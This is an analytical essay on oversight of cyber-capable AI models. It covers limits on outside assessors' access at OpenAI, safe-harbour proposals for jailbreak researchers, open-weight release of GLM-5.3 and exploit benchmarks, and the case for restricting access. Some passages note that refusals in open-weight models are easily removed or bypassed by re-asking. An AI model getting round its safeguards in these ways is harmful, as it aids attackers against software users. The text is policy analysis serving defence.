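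OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo because sharing it is technically infeasible, or to protect security or intellectual property. It may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot, in which OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and METR and Redwood could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

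A separate rule covers what employees tell Apollo. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after verifying it independently, perhaps from a log, or getting formal confirmation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from employees' careless remarks, but it makes casual conversation much less useful to an assessor.

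Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly turned down. The work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weak outside check on the company.

### Whether this is employee-like access

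Many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). She argued that interviews help assessors find their blind spots.

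Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made the same charge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Being fired may have made the three harsher about OpenAI, but anyone can compare this claim with the published terms.

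OpenAI said it was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for judging its safety claims. It had designed the rules with their input, to balance access against security and confidentiality. Assessors could ask to speak to staff who were not on the approved list. OpenAI also pointed out that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, and said it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

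Giving assessors access does create a security risk, because an assessor who could download an unreleased model would be a valuable target. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI dealt with much of this risk in the summer pilot, when METR and Redwood were escorted on site and used company devices that never left the building. Security is a good reason for OpenAI to control files and computers, but a much weaker reason for it to decide which of its engineers may speak to an assessor.

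Narrow scopes are easier to defend, at least for first studies. METR could learn a lot from the full records of one large training run, perhaps more than from a brief review of the whole company. However, its findings would apply only to that run, and OpenAI acknowledged that the study covered less than METR had proposed. METR had also asked to examine internal incidents. thezvi notes that none of the four studies checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The announced tasks also don't cover its vetting of Daybreak users.

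The lack of agreed standards is a poor excuse, because OpenAI had at least two examples to follow. In October METR had proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. It had also said that assessors should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Anthropic had published its terms for METR a month before OpenAI signed. METR now has very different access at the two companies, although it presumably poses much the same security risk to both.

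The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, because an employee can read colleagues' messages and ask anyone a question, and the assessors cannot. Still, the programme gives outsiders much more than they usually had before. In November 2025, OpenAI described its outside testing mainly as letting expert teams apply their own methods to early versions of a model. The programme adds training data and monitoring records, and Apollo's right to report a refused confirmation will make some omissions visible.

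### Researchers without an agreement

Most people who study these models have no agreement with the developer. They use public accounts, and a researcher who tries to break a safeguard looks much like a criminal doing the same thing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reported that developers' terms often prohibited methods that safety research needs, such as jailbreaking. A company could suspend a researcher's account without much explanation, and the researcher might also face claims under computer misuse or copyright law. The paper argued that even if companies rarely sued, the possibility of a lawsuit discouraged people from doing the research or publishing it.

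They proposed a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action over research done in good faith and disclosed responsibly. The technical safe harbour would protect such researchers' accounts from suspension. To stop companies from favouring friendly researchers, they suggested letting trusted third parties such as universities approve participants, or giving suspended users a transparent way to appeal.

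The main objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. The authors proposed tying protection to conduct, including following the company's disclosure rules, so that anyone who used a jailbreak to harm others would lose it. This works better for legal action, which comes after the conduct and can take it into account. An automated system that suspends accounts has to act at once, often based on a few prompts, so independent approval in advance is more useful there. With a model as capable as Mythos, a developer could reasonably want to know who the researcher is before relaxing any restrictions.

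Copyright law has not given researchers legal protection. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of generative AI, because it thought the obstacles to this research came mainly from the platforms' control over their own services.

OpenAI and Anthropic now mostly offer individuals permission for particular tasks. Their vetted cyber programmes accept independent applicants, but the programmes are for authorised work on software and do not appear to protect someone who attacks the model's own safeguards and publishes the results. Bug bounties come closer to doing so. In 2025 both companies offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of certain safeguards. Participants had to be accepted first, and OpenAI's biology bounty required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Companies pay for the flaws they want to hear about,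 so bounties are a poor substitute for a right to publish other flaws.

Evaluators who do have agreements also want protection. In a public letter in September, they asked for control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Reuters saw a contract, of a kind that some evaluation firms sign, that prohibited publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

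### Public promises about outside testing

In September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which publicly committed the six companies to outside evaluation. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", so October commentary on the "Joint Commitment" refers to the same agreement.

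The accord commits each company to four layers of control. The company puts technical controls on its models, and an internal team checks whether they work. The company must also engage an independent auditor or evaluator to assess its controls and monitoring. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord does not define how much access an auditor must have. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method, leaving the companies to meet regularly and develop standards. OpenAI said that its November programme supports its commitments under the accord. If so, the programme's six weeks of access to selected models may count towards the same commitments as METR's much broader access at Anthropic.

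Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the voluntary accord as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing these models unanswered. The accord's text allows for the measures to become law later. Until then, a company that hired a weak auditor would risk embarrassment but no penalty under the accord, and the public might never learn how weak the auditor was.

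The Paris call for AI safety and security, announced in November, has support from more governments but fewer of the largest developers. BetaKit reports that Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands backed it, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and Canada's Cohere. The companies promised to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. They also agreed to disclose their most advanced models' abilities, limitations and risks, and to follow common technical standards.

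The US and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the call. "Some" independent testing is a very low bar, which Anthropic and OpenAI had met before they signed. The promise of common technical standards could matter more if those standards cover what assessors may see, whom they may question and what they may publish.

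## Comparison with open release

Most of the controls described so far, from identity checks to 30-day logs, work only because the developer decides where its model runs. A developer that publishes the weights can no longer decide this. In late August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, published the weights of GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws. By early September, the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, showed 410,074 downloads in a month, along with 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones.

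### What publishing weights removes

Nobody who downloaded GLM-5.3 had to prove who they were or say what they wanted it for. Z.ai cannot read their prompts, and they would still have their copies if it removed the download page. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

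A published model keeps its trained refusals, but they offer little protection. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that someone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. The institute's testers did not need to retrain DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. It occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved working out what a compiled program does, but complied after they asked again a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, would help develop exploits even with its safeguards intact. The model also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison.

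Hardware is a modest obstacle to running GLM-5.3. Its 753 billion parameters take up about 750 gigabytes of memory even at one byte each, far more than a home computer has, but people can rent suitable servers. Running costs are also low. UK AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones, its 20-hour simulated attack, cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

### What it allows

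The absence of monitoring also helps honest users. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can search its payment software for vulnerabilities without sending the code, or a list of unfixed flaws, to anyone else. It doesn't have to negotiate an exemption from a data-retention rule or trust a developer's staff not to read its prompts.

Open release also makes users less dependent on one company or government. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5 under the June export order. During the July break-in at Hugging Face, American models refused to help, so the company turned to GLM-5.2, an open model.

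Open release lets researchers repeat each other's experiments on an identical copy of a model years later because, as UK AISI points out, a provider cannot change or withdraw weights that people already hold. Anyone with the weights can also study the model's internal activity without an agreement with the developer, and UK AISI's Model Transparency team does some of its work this way.

People disagree about how much open release helps defenders. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety advocate Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both points are reasonable. Hugging Face had engineers who could use a very large model during an attack,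 but most hospitals don't have such engineers.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes judging open release by its marginal risk, which is the expected harm with the weights public minus the expected harm without them. Harm from attacks that use older open models, jailbroken commercial models, ordinary hacking software or human skill counts towards the baseline. Showing that a model can write an exploit is therefore weak evidence of marginal risk until someone checks what attackers could do without it.

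In April 2026, no model comparable to Mythos Preview was public. Publishing its weights would have given every attacker an ability they could not get elsewhere, so the marginal risk for exploit writing would have been high.

Releasing a model adds much less risk if criminals can already get similar help from another public model. The public release of Fable 5 in June lowered the marginal risk of publishing a similar model's weights only a little, because an attacker using Fable 5 would first have to get past its filters without Anthropic noticing.

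A better baseline for GLM-5.3 is Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which had announced the weights for the end of July. Z.ai's own tests give very different answers for two abilities:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 80.0% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (developing exploits) | 32.2% | 54.4% |

Publishing GLM-5.3 added little to attackers' ability to find flaws but a lot to their ability to exploit them. Z.ai had an interest in a high score for its own model, but its figure for Kimi K3 is credible because CAISI independently measured 32% on ExploitBench.

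The choice of baseline can also hide a large change. GLM-5.2, published in June, scored 24.4% on the same exploit test, so Moonshot could have argued that Kimi K3 added only about eight points. If each developer compares its model only with the most recent one, small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody assessed. In this case, the best open-weight score more than doubled in under three months.

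Some people have tried to settle the question by looking for actual harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier argument that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos. More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, he had seen little public evidence of harm, and he concluded that an open-weight release of Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine". A series of critical vulnerability disclosures in widely used software, which people called "Black October", then followed. On 30 October Lambert largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it.

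His comparison between August and April is weak. Defenders had spent months fixing software with Mythos and other models before GLM-5.3 appeared, and in April they would have had no such preparation. A month is also a short time to detect break-ins, because attackers try to stay hidden. But Black October does not prove him wrong either, because a disclosure shows that somebody found a flaw, not that an attacker used it or that an open-weight model was involved.

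Lambert is more convincing when he says that a working exploit is only one step in an attack. A criminal with a browser exploit still has to get people to visit a malicious website and then profit from what the exploit collects. GLM-5.3 could help with those steps too, but an exploit score does not measure how well it would do so.

### How far open-weight models trail

Estimates of the lag vary because they measure different abilities. The table adds each lag to 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, to show when open-weight models would match it. Anthropic's forecast instead counts from 2 June, the day the company made it.

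| Measure | Published | Lag | Implied date for a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months on average | Early August 2026 |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro | Early August to early September 2026 |
| UK AISI, simulated networks | July 2026 | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 | Early November 2026 |
| Epoch AI, cyber ability | October 2026 | 6–7 months for GLM-5.3 | Early October to early November 2026 |
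| Anthropic's forecast | June 2026 | 6–12 months from the forecast | Early December 2026 to early June 2027 |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, based its May figure on an index that combines many benchmarks, most of them unrelated to security. It found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of eight points on this index since January, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

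UK AISI measured cyber skills directly by giving each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability close to that of Opus 4.6. On The Last Ones, which requires a model to sustain a long attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the strongest models even then. A lag of "4 to 7 months" is therefore too short an estimate for DeepSeek on long attacks.

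UK AISI gave less weight to the simulated networks because it has only a few. It also thought its setup slightly underestimated open-weight models, since the testers had not tuned it to get their best performance. More importantly for Mythos, GLM-5.2 only had to match models from February or earlier to produce these results. UK AISI warned that the results did not predict whether open models would repeat the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

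A sudden improvement in closed models can lengthen the lag even if open models keep improving at the same rate. This may be why the newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is longer than the institute's four months on short tasks. The two organisations also used different tests, so the longer estimate does not prove that open models have fallen further behind.

Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch's four months for general ability would become nearly eight, and the implied date would move from early August to about the start of December. The post also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting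 companies for Chinese models, and those companies may run the models badly.

On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that "many other AI companies" would have models in the same class as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. A company could do both without publishing its model's weights, and a single open-weight model would not show that "many" companies had reached that class. The 6-to-12-month period had only just begun in early December.

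### What appeared after Mythos Preview

Fable 5 reached the public, with safeguards, on 9 June, 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to release the weights two weeks later. If it kept to that schedule, the weights came out around 28 August, 143 days after the Mythos announcement and 80 days after Fable's release.

GLM-5.3 therefore appeared within the predicted period of early August to early November, but it probably did not match Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Z.ai's comparison includes Fable 5 but not Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, by 84.5% to 83.8%, but was far behind on ExploitBench, with 54.4% to Fable 5's 78.0%. On ExploitGym, it solved 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, compared with 247 for Fable 5. Z.ai says the Fable 5 scores include the fallback to a weaker model, so they may understate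 what the unfiltered model could do.

Epoch's result supports the same conclusion, though the dates are somewhat uncertain. Counting the 6 to 7 months back from GLM-5.3's announcement puts the model at the level closed models had reached between mid-January and mid-February, well before Mythos Preview. Counting back from Epoch's publication date of 16 October gives mid-March to mid-April, which only just includes Mythos Preview. Testing GLM-5.3 on The Last Ones would allow a more direct comparison, because UK AISI has already scored Mythos Preview on it.

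Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* on 1 July that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, based partly on tests by the security company Semgrep. Those tests were targeted detection tasks, much narrower than the work that made Mythos Preview famous. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, so the claim of a general match is wrong.

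To reproduce Anthropic's findings properly, a tester would have to give an open-weight model the same code without saying where the flaw was. Even then, if the model was trained after April, its training data might include descriptions of the OpenBSD bug. A success would be hard to interpret unless the tester could rule this out.

Epoch's separate experiment on Firefox is a better guide to what attackers can now do. When developers of open-source software fix a flaw, the corrected code often becomes public before users receive the update, and anyone can work out the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. On 29 October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. One exploit would let an attacker copy files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious website.

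Anthropic's Firefox test of Mythos Preview also started from known flaws, but its success rate cannot be compared with Epoch's because the flaws and test conditions differed. Epoch's result matters because the fixes had not yet reached users. Publishing a patch can give anyone with about $1,000 and a downloaded model a chance to exploit the flaw before users receive the fix.

### Testing before publication

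A developer cannot reverse a decision to publish weights. Z.ai used its two-week delay to test and strengthen GLM-5.3's safety controls, while giving selected security partners access in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the registration that Anthropic and OpenAI still require for their most capable cyber models.

Two weeks is very little time for the partners to find flaws and get them fixed, given how slowly maintainers patched those Anthropic reported. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws in total, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical in severity. It also started a programme that scans open-source projects for their maintainers and can continue after the weights are released.

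The developer may not know in advance what it needs to test. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks but said the model's cyber ability had developed faster than expected. All of the improvement over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from large amounts of data. Other people can do further post-training on published weights, and many users can remove the model's refusals this way. A developer should therefore test a copy that it has retrained to refuse nothing, as well as testing the refusals themselves.

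Government institutes have examined these models mostly after publication. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 once Moonshot had released the weights, and CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 in July, after its June release. When the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together, its safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Such findings help defenders prepare, but they are much more useful to a developer that can still decide against releasing the weights.

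### Weights published abroad

The June export order worked because Anthropic is an American company that runs its own service. Z.ai publishes its model weights from China, so the Commerce Department has no comparable service to shut down. The government could restrict American websites and companies that host the weights, but foreign attackers could keep using copies they already had.

The White House's voluntary framework for testing models so far does not cover open-source models, The Next Web reports. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* says officials discussed such models with industry representatives at a meeting in August, but those present gave no details.

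The United States has more influence over how Chinese developers train their next models. A US rule that took effect on 19 November covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had expected to release GLM-5.5 in November but was behind schedule. One source thought the rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year without any overseas computing.

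Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that these limits would mainly affect the large training runs behind flagship models. They would probably have done less to stop GLM-5.3, because Z.ai built it from an existing base model. Chan expects American companies' efforts to stop distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, to affect such intermediate releases sooner. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation.

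If distillation explains part of the short lag, keeping a model private also slows its open-weight competitors, because they have fewer of its outputs to learn from. The evidence for distillation is still thin. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked for comment for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

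China can regulate publication by its own developers more directly. In October its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, and its science ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and began requiring exporters to register them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporting a model's weights would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

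- its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on measures such as overall performance or a specialised ability.

GLM-5.3 has well under two trillion parameters, and no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10²⁶ calculations by 20 October. But a model with a strong cyber score might still rank in a top ten. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) adds that some technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would also need a licence.

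The draft restricts open release much less than these thresholds suggest. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers. The ministry has proposed automatic licences for future open releases, according to JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm. The proposal was still a draft in mid-November. ChinaTalk points out that the exclusion gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before the rule is final.

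## The case for restricting access, premise by premise

Open-weight models tend to catch up within months, so a developer that restricts its best model mainly delays attackers. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what defenders do with the time and on who has to go without the model.

### The argument in its strongest form

In May 2025, almost a year before Project Glasswing, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a plan for what they called "differential access". A developer would shape who can use a model's cyber abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. The plan has three options:

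- Promote access, for lower-risk abilities. The developer opens the model to everyone, or helps defenders adopt it with early access and funding.
- Manage access, for medium risks. Vetted users get more than the public does, usually in tiers, and the developer monitors them.
- Deny by default, for the highest risks, such as a model that gives a small criminal gang the abilities of a state. A few defenders get the model, or its owner runs it for them and hands over the results.

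Even the strictest option gives some defenders access, because a hostile state could build or steal an equivalent model, and all defenders would be unprepared if none had used one. Restricted access is therefore meant to avoid the dangers of both open release and keeping a model from everyone. Two of the IAPS researchers, Ee and Kraprayoon, note in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that their plan had included a small coalition with organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which later joined Glasswing.

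The full argument needs five premises:

1. The model adds materially to what attackers can do.
2. Defenders who get it first can remove enough weaknesses before attackers catch up.
3. Someone can tell defenders from attackers.
4. Access stays within the chosen group for long enough.
5. The harm averted exceeds the cost to those left out, and whoever chooses the group has the standing to do so.

If all five premises hold, the developer should restrict the model for a time. If only the second fails, restriction still postpones some attacks, but defenders are no better prepared when the attacks come.

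### How much the model adds for attackers

In April, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that a growing number of people wondered whether Anthropic was the AI industry's "boy who cried wolf". According to Futurism, he added that the company would have a serious credibility problem if the threats from Mythos did not materialise.

Sacks's test cannot settle the question, because if no wave of attacks came, the danger might have been small all along, or defenders might have fixed the important flaws in time. His colleagues took the danger seriously enough to oppose Anthropic's April expansion, partly on security grounds.

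Daniel Stenberg of the curl project had better evidence because he had seen the model's report on his own code. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, more than Mythos did. But Stenberg acknowledged that those tools went first and found the easier bugs, and that few projects test their code as heavily as curl. The scan also measured only how well Mythos finds flaws, whereas the model's largest reported lead over earlier models was in writing exploits.

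Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, suspects that Anthropic had a commercial motive for restricting access to Mythos. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, he argues that the model was very expensive to run, that Anthropic seemed to lack the resources for a general release, and that hinting at unproven abilities was a good way to raise the company's valuation. He adds that the security company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. The reproduction proves little if someone told those models where to look.

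Yet Schneier also writes that "the truth is scary", because many models are getting good at finding and exploiting flaws. This is the best reply to the charge of exaggeration. The premise is about marginal risk, so it does not require Mythos to be unique. Its ability to write exploits probably did add to the risk in April, but attackers have gained other options since, so a restriction that made sense in April needs a new justification by December.

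Because real-world harm is hard to estimate, the IAPS plan suggests using a model's skill as a stand-in, measured on a UK AISI scale that runs from no cybersecurity skill to that of a well-resourced state. But a skilled model adds little to an attack if the attacker's main difficulty is something else, such as turning stolen data into money. The plan concedes that a particular level of restriction is difficult to justify without detailed attack scenarios.

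### What defenders can do with a head start

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that tiering access to the best tools is not the most effective defence. Attackers get in through software bugs, so defence depends on finding and patching them. Access to Mythos helps find bugs, but by November maintainers had patched only about an eighth of those Anthropic had reported to them.

Some supporters of restriction share this concern. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, warn that finding flaws faster gives attackers more openings if the organisations running the software cannot fix them. Hospitals and utilities need their systems running all day, and installing every patch would disrupt them. Cost is also an obstacle, since Mythos was roughly 25 times as expensive to run as smaller models.

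Partial repair also helps less than it seems. Suppose a program has ten flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the attacker has an independent 20% chance of finding each. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Fixing five of the flaws lowers that chance only to 67%, and fixing nine lowers it to 20%. These numbers are invented, and in practice defenders can first fix the flaws that are easiest to find, which helps more. But the example shows why a program can remain nearly as easy to break into after many of its bugs are repaired.

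Head starts have worked in some cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how CERT Polska, a Polish cyber-response team, used the company's models to help find six vulnerabilities in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already observed. OpenAI also cites a November report by ENISA and CERT-EU, another EU cybersecurity body, on a review of 27 software projects with several companies' models. Maintainers had assessed 88 potential flaws and confirmed 95% of them as real. OpenAI chose these examples to promote its programme, but the Polish one shows the full sequence from discovery to a blocked attack.

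Such cases do not show that defenders gain more than attackers overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI could change cyber conflict and finds no single answer to which side benefits. The second premise is most plausible for software such as a browser, whose maker owns the code and can send updates directly to users. It is much less plausible for an old control system in a water plant.

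Ee and Kraprayoon accept much of this criticism. They compare restricted access to a quarantine, which provides time but not a cure, and warn against repeating China's experience with Covid-19. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA ones and too few elderly people took them. Many people died when the controls ended. To avoid a similar failure in cybersecurity, they want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that work in places like hospitals, and send engineers to install them.

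### Telling defenders from attackers

The IAPS plan ranks possible members by "maturity" and "criticality". A mature organisation has good security and enough skilled staff to use the model. A critical one runs something that many others depend on. Neither criterion measures an organisation's intentions. The plan does exclude organisations with a history of malicious behaviour, but this stops only those that have been caught.

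Better vetting would still produce mistakes, and most of them would hurt honest applicants. Suppose 100,000 people apply and one in 1,000 is an attacker. If the developer detects nine in ten attackers but wrongly refuses one in ten honest applicants, it admits ten attackers and turns away 9,990 honest people. With stricter checks, it would admit fewer attackers but probably refuse more honest applicants. The rates are invented, but the number of applicants is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of how many people will need such tools.

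However, a developer only needs a group with few attackers and a good chance of noticing when a member misbehaves, not perfect knowledge of everyone's intentions. An article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence, recommends "verified, logged, and auditable access" for qualified defenders, with a way to admit new ones quickly in an emergency. The developer can also give less trusted users a narrower tool, such as Claude Security. The third premise is therefore reasonable for small groups and narrow tools, but much less reasonable for exploit-writing models offered to hundreds of thousands of people.

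### How long access stays closed

An attacker does not need the restricted model if an equal one exists elsewhere. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that most assessments suggest China either already has comparable abilities or will develop them in slightly less than a year. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones. Attackers can also target the contractors and partner organisations that help run or use a restricted model, and outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos through a contractor within weeks.

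These facts matter most if the aim is to stop a well-resourced state, which restricting a commercial model was never likely to do for long. A ransomware gang, by contrast, cannot train a large model and may have to wait for somebody to publish one. Delaying such gangs by four to seven months has some value even if Chinese intelligence has an equivalent model the whole time.

"Long enough" also depends on the target. A browser maker can find a flaw, fix it and update most users in that time. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that flaws in computer chips, such as Spectre and Meltdown, can persist for decades because owners have to replace the hardware to get rid of them. A few months' notice lets defenders prepare workarounds but does not remove the flaw.

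### Who bears the cost and who decides

In April the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Politico he was deeply concerned that technology companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle these risks. He wanted governments or third parties to be able to review the technology. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, objected to a private company controlling models with such far-reaching effects and called for disclosure rules and oversight. The Decoder reports on both interviews.

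Anthropic can reply that a company may refuse to sell a dangerous product without anyone's permission. That is persuasive when it refuses everyone. Once it supplies some banks and security firms but not their rivals, it affects competition and public safety, and people outside the company have a fair claim to know its rules. Anthropic could also say that no public body was ready in April to decide who should get access, and that waiting for one would have wasted the head start. This was a strong excuse at first, but it gets weaker with every month that the companies keep making the decision themselves.

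Letting a government decide who gets access does not by itself solve the problem. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Trump administration had begun dictating which companies could use new models. A White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approves private companies' AI releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). If the government denies making the decision, an excluded company has nobody to appeal to. The reasons for a decision can also be disputed. Officials objected to Anthropic's April expansion partly by citing a shortage of computing power, which Anthropic denied, according to Futurism.

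The complaint about selection rules is much stronger because the White House has not published its framework. Stan reports that more than 25 groups asked for its release in September, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest developers. In *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, The Information wrote that membership of the "trusted partner" programme may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and says it is still unknown who may read the framework.

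A large company that helps shape the rules for choosing partners can make sure it qualifies, and may then get months of exclusive use. The IAPS researchers recognised that favouring some defenders could raise competition and antitrust problems, but considered these beyond their expertise. They also suggested protecting coalition members from some antitrust claims, which could make the problem worse unless lawmakers drew the protection narrowly.

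Most people without access to the model live outside the United States. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) lists the British institute, the EU and the Financial Stability Board, a global financial watchdog, among those that had received access, offers or briefings, and describes the rest of the world as excluded. Even close allies lost access for a time. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, said the government should not have withheld Mythos from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*). By October, Britain was preparing to call for international regulation (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026).

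The fifth premise has two parts, that the decision-maker chooses well and that it has the standing to choose, and either can be true without the other. A company with no public mandate might choose well and prevent a great deal of harm, while a legislature might choose badly. On the available evidence, it is uncertain how much harm companies' restrictions prevent, but fairly clear that companies lack standing. Published criteria, written reasons and appeals would fix much of the problem of standing without opening the model to everyone.

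### A volunteer who maintains a library

Stenberg is almost an ideal candidate for access. His project, curl, has more than twenty billion installations, and his years of public work show that he repairs software. In April, Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, offered him access to Mythos. He signed a contract and waited for weeks, but never got the model. Someone else with access scanned curl for him.

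Stenberg did not mind much, because he had little time to experiment with prompts anyway. His case supports the IAPS idea of running a model on a defender's behalf. A scan gives a volunteer most of the benefit without creating another account for attackers to steal, though someone still has to check the results and write the fixes.

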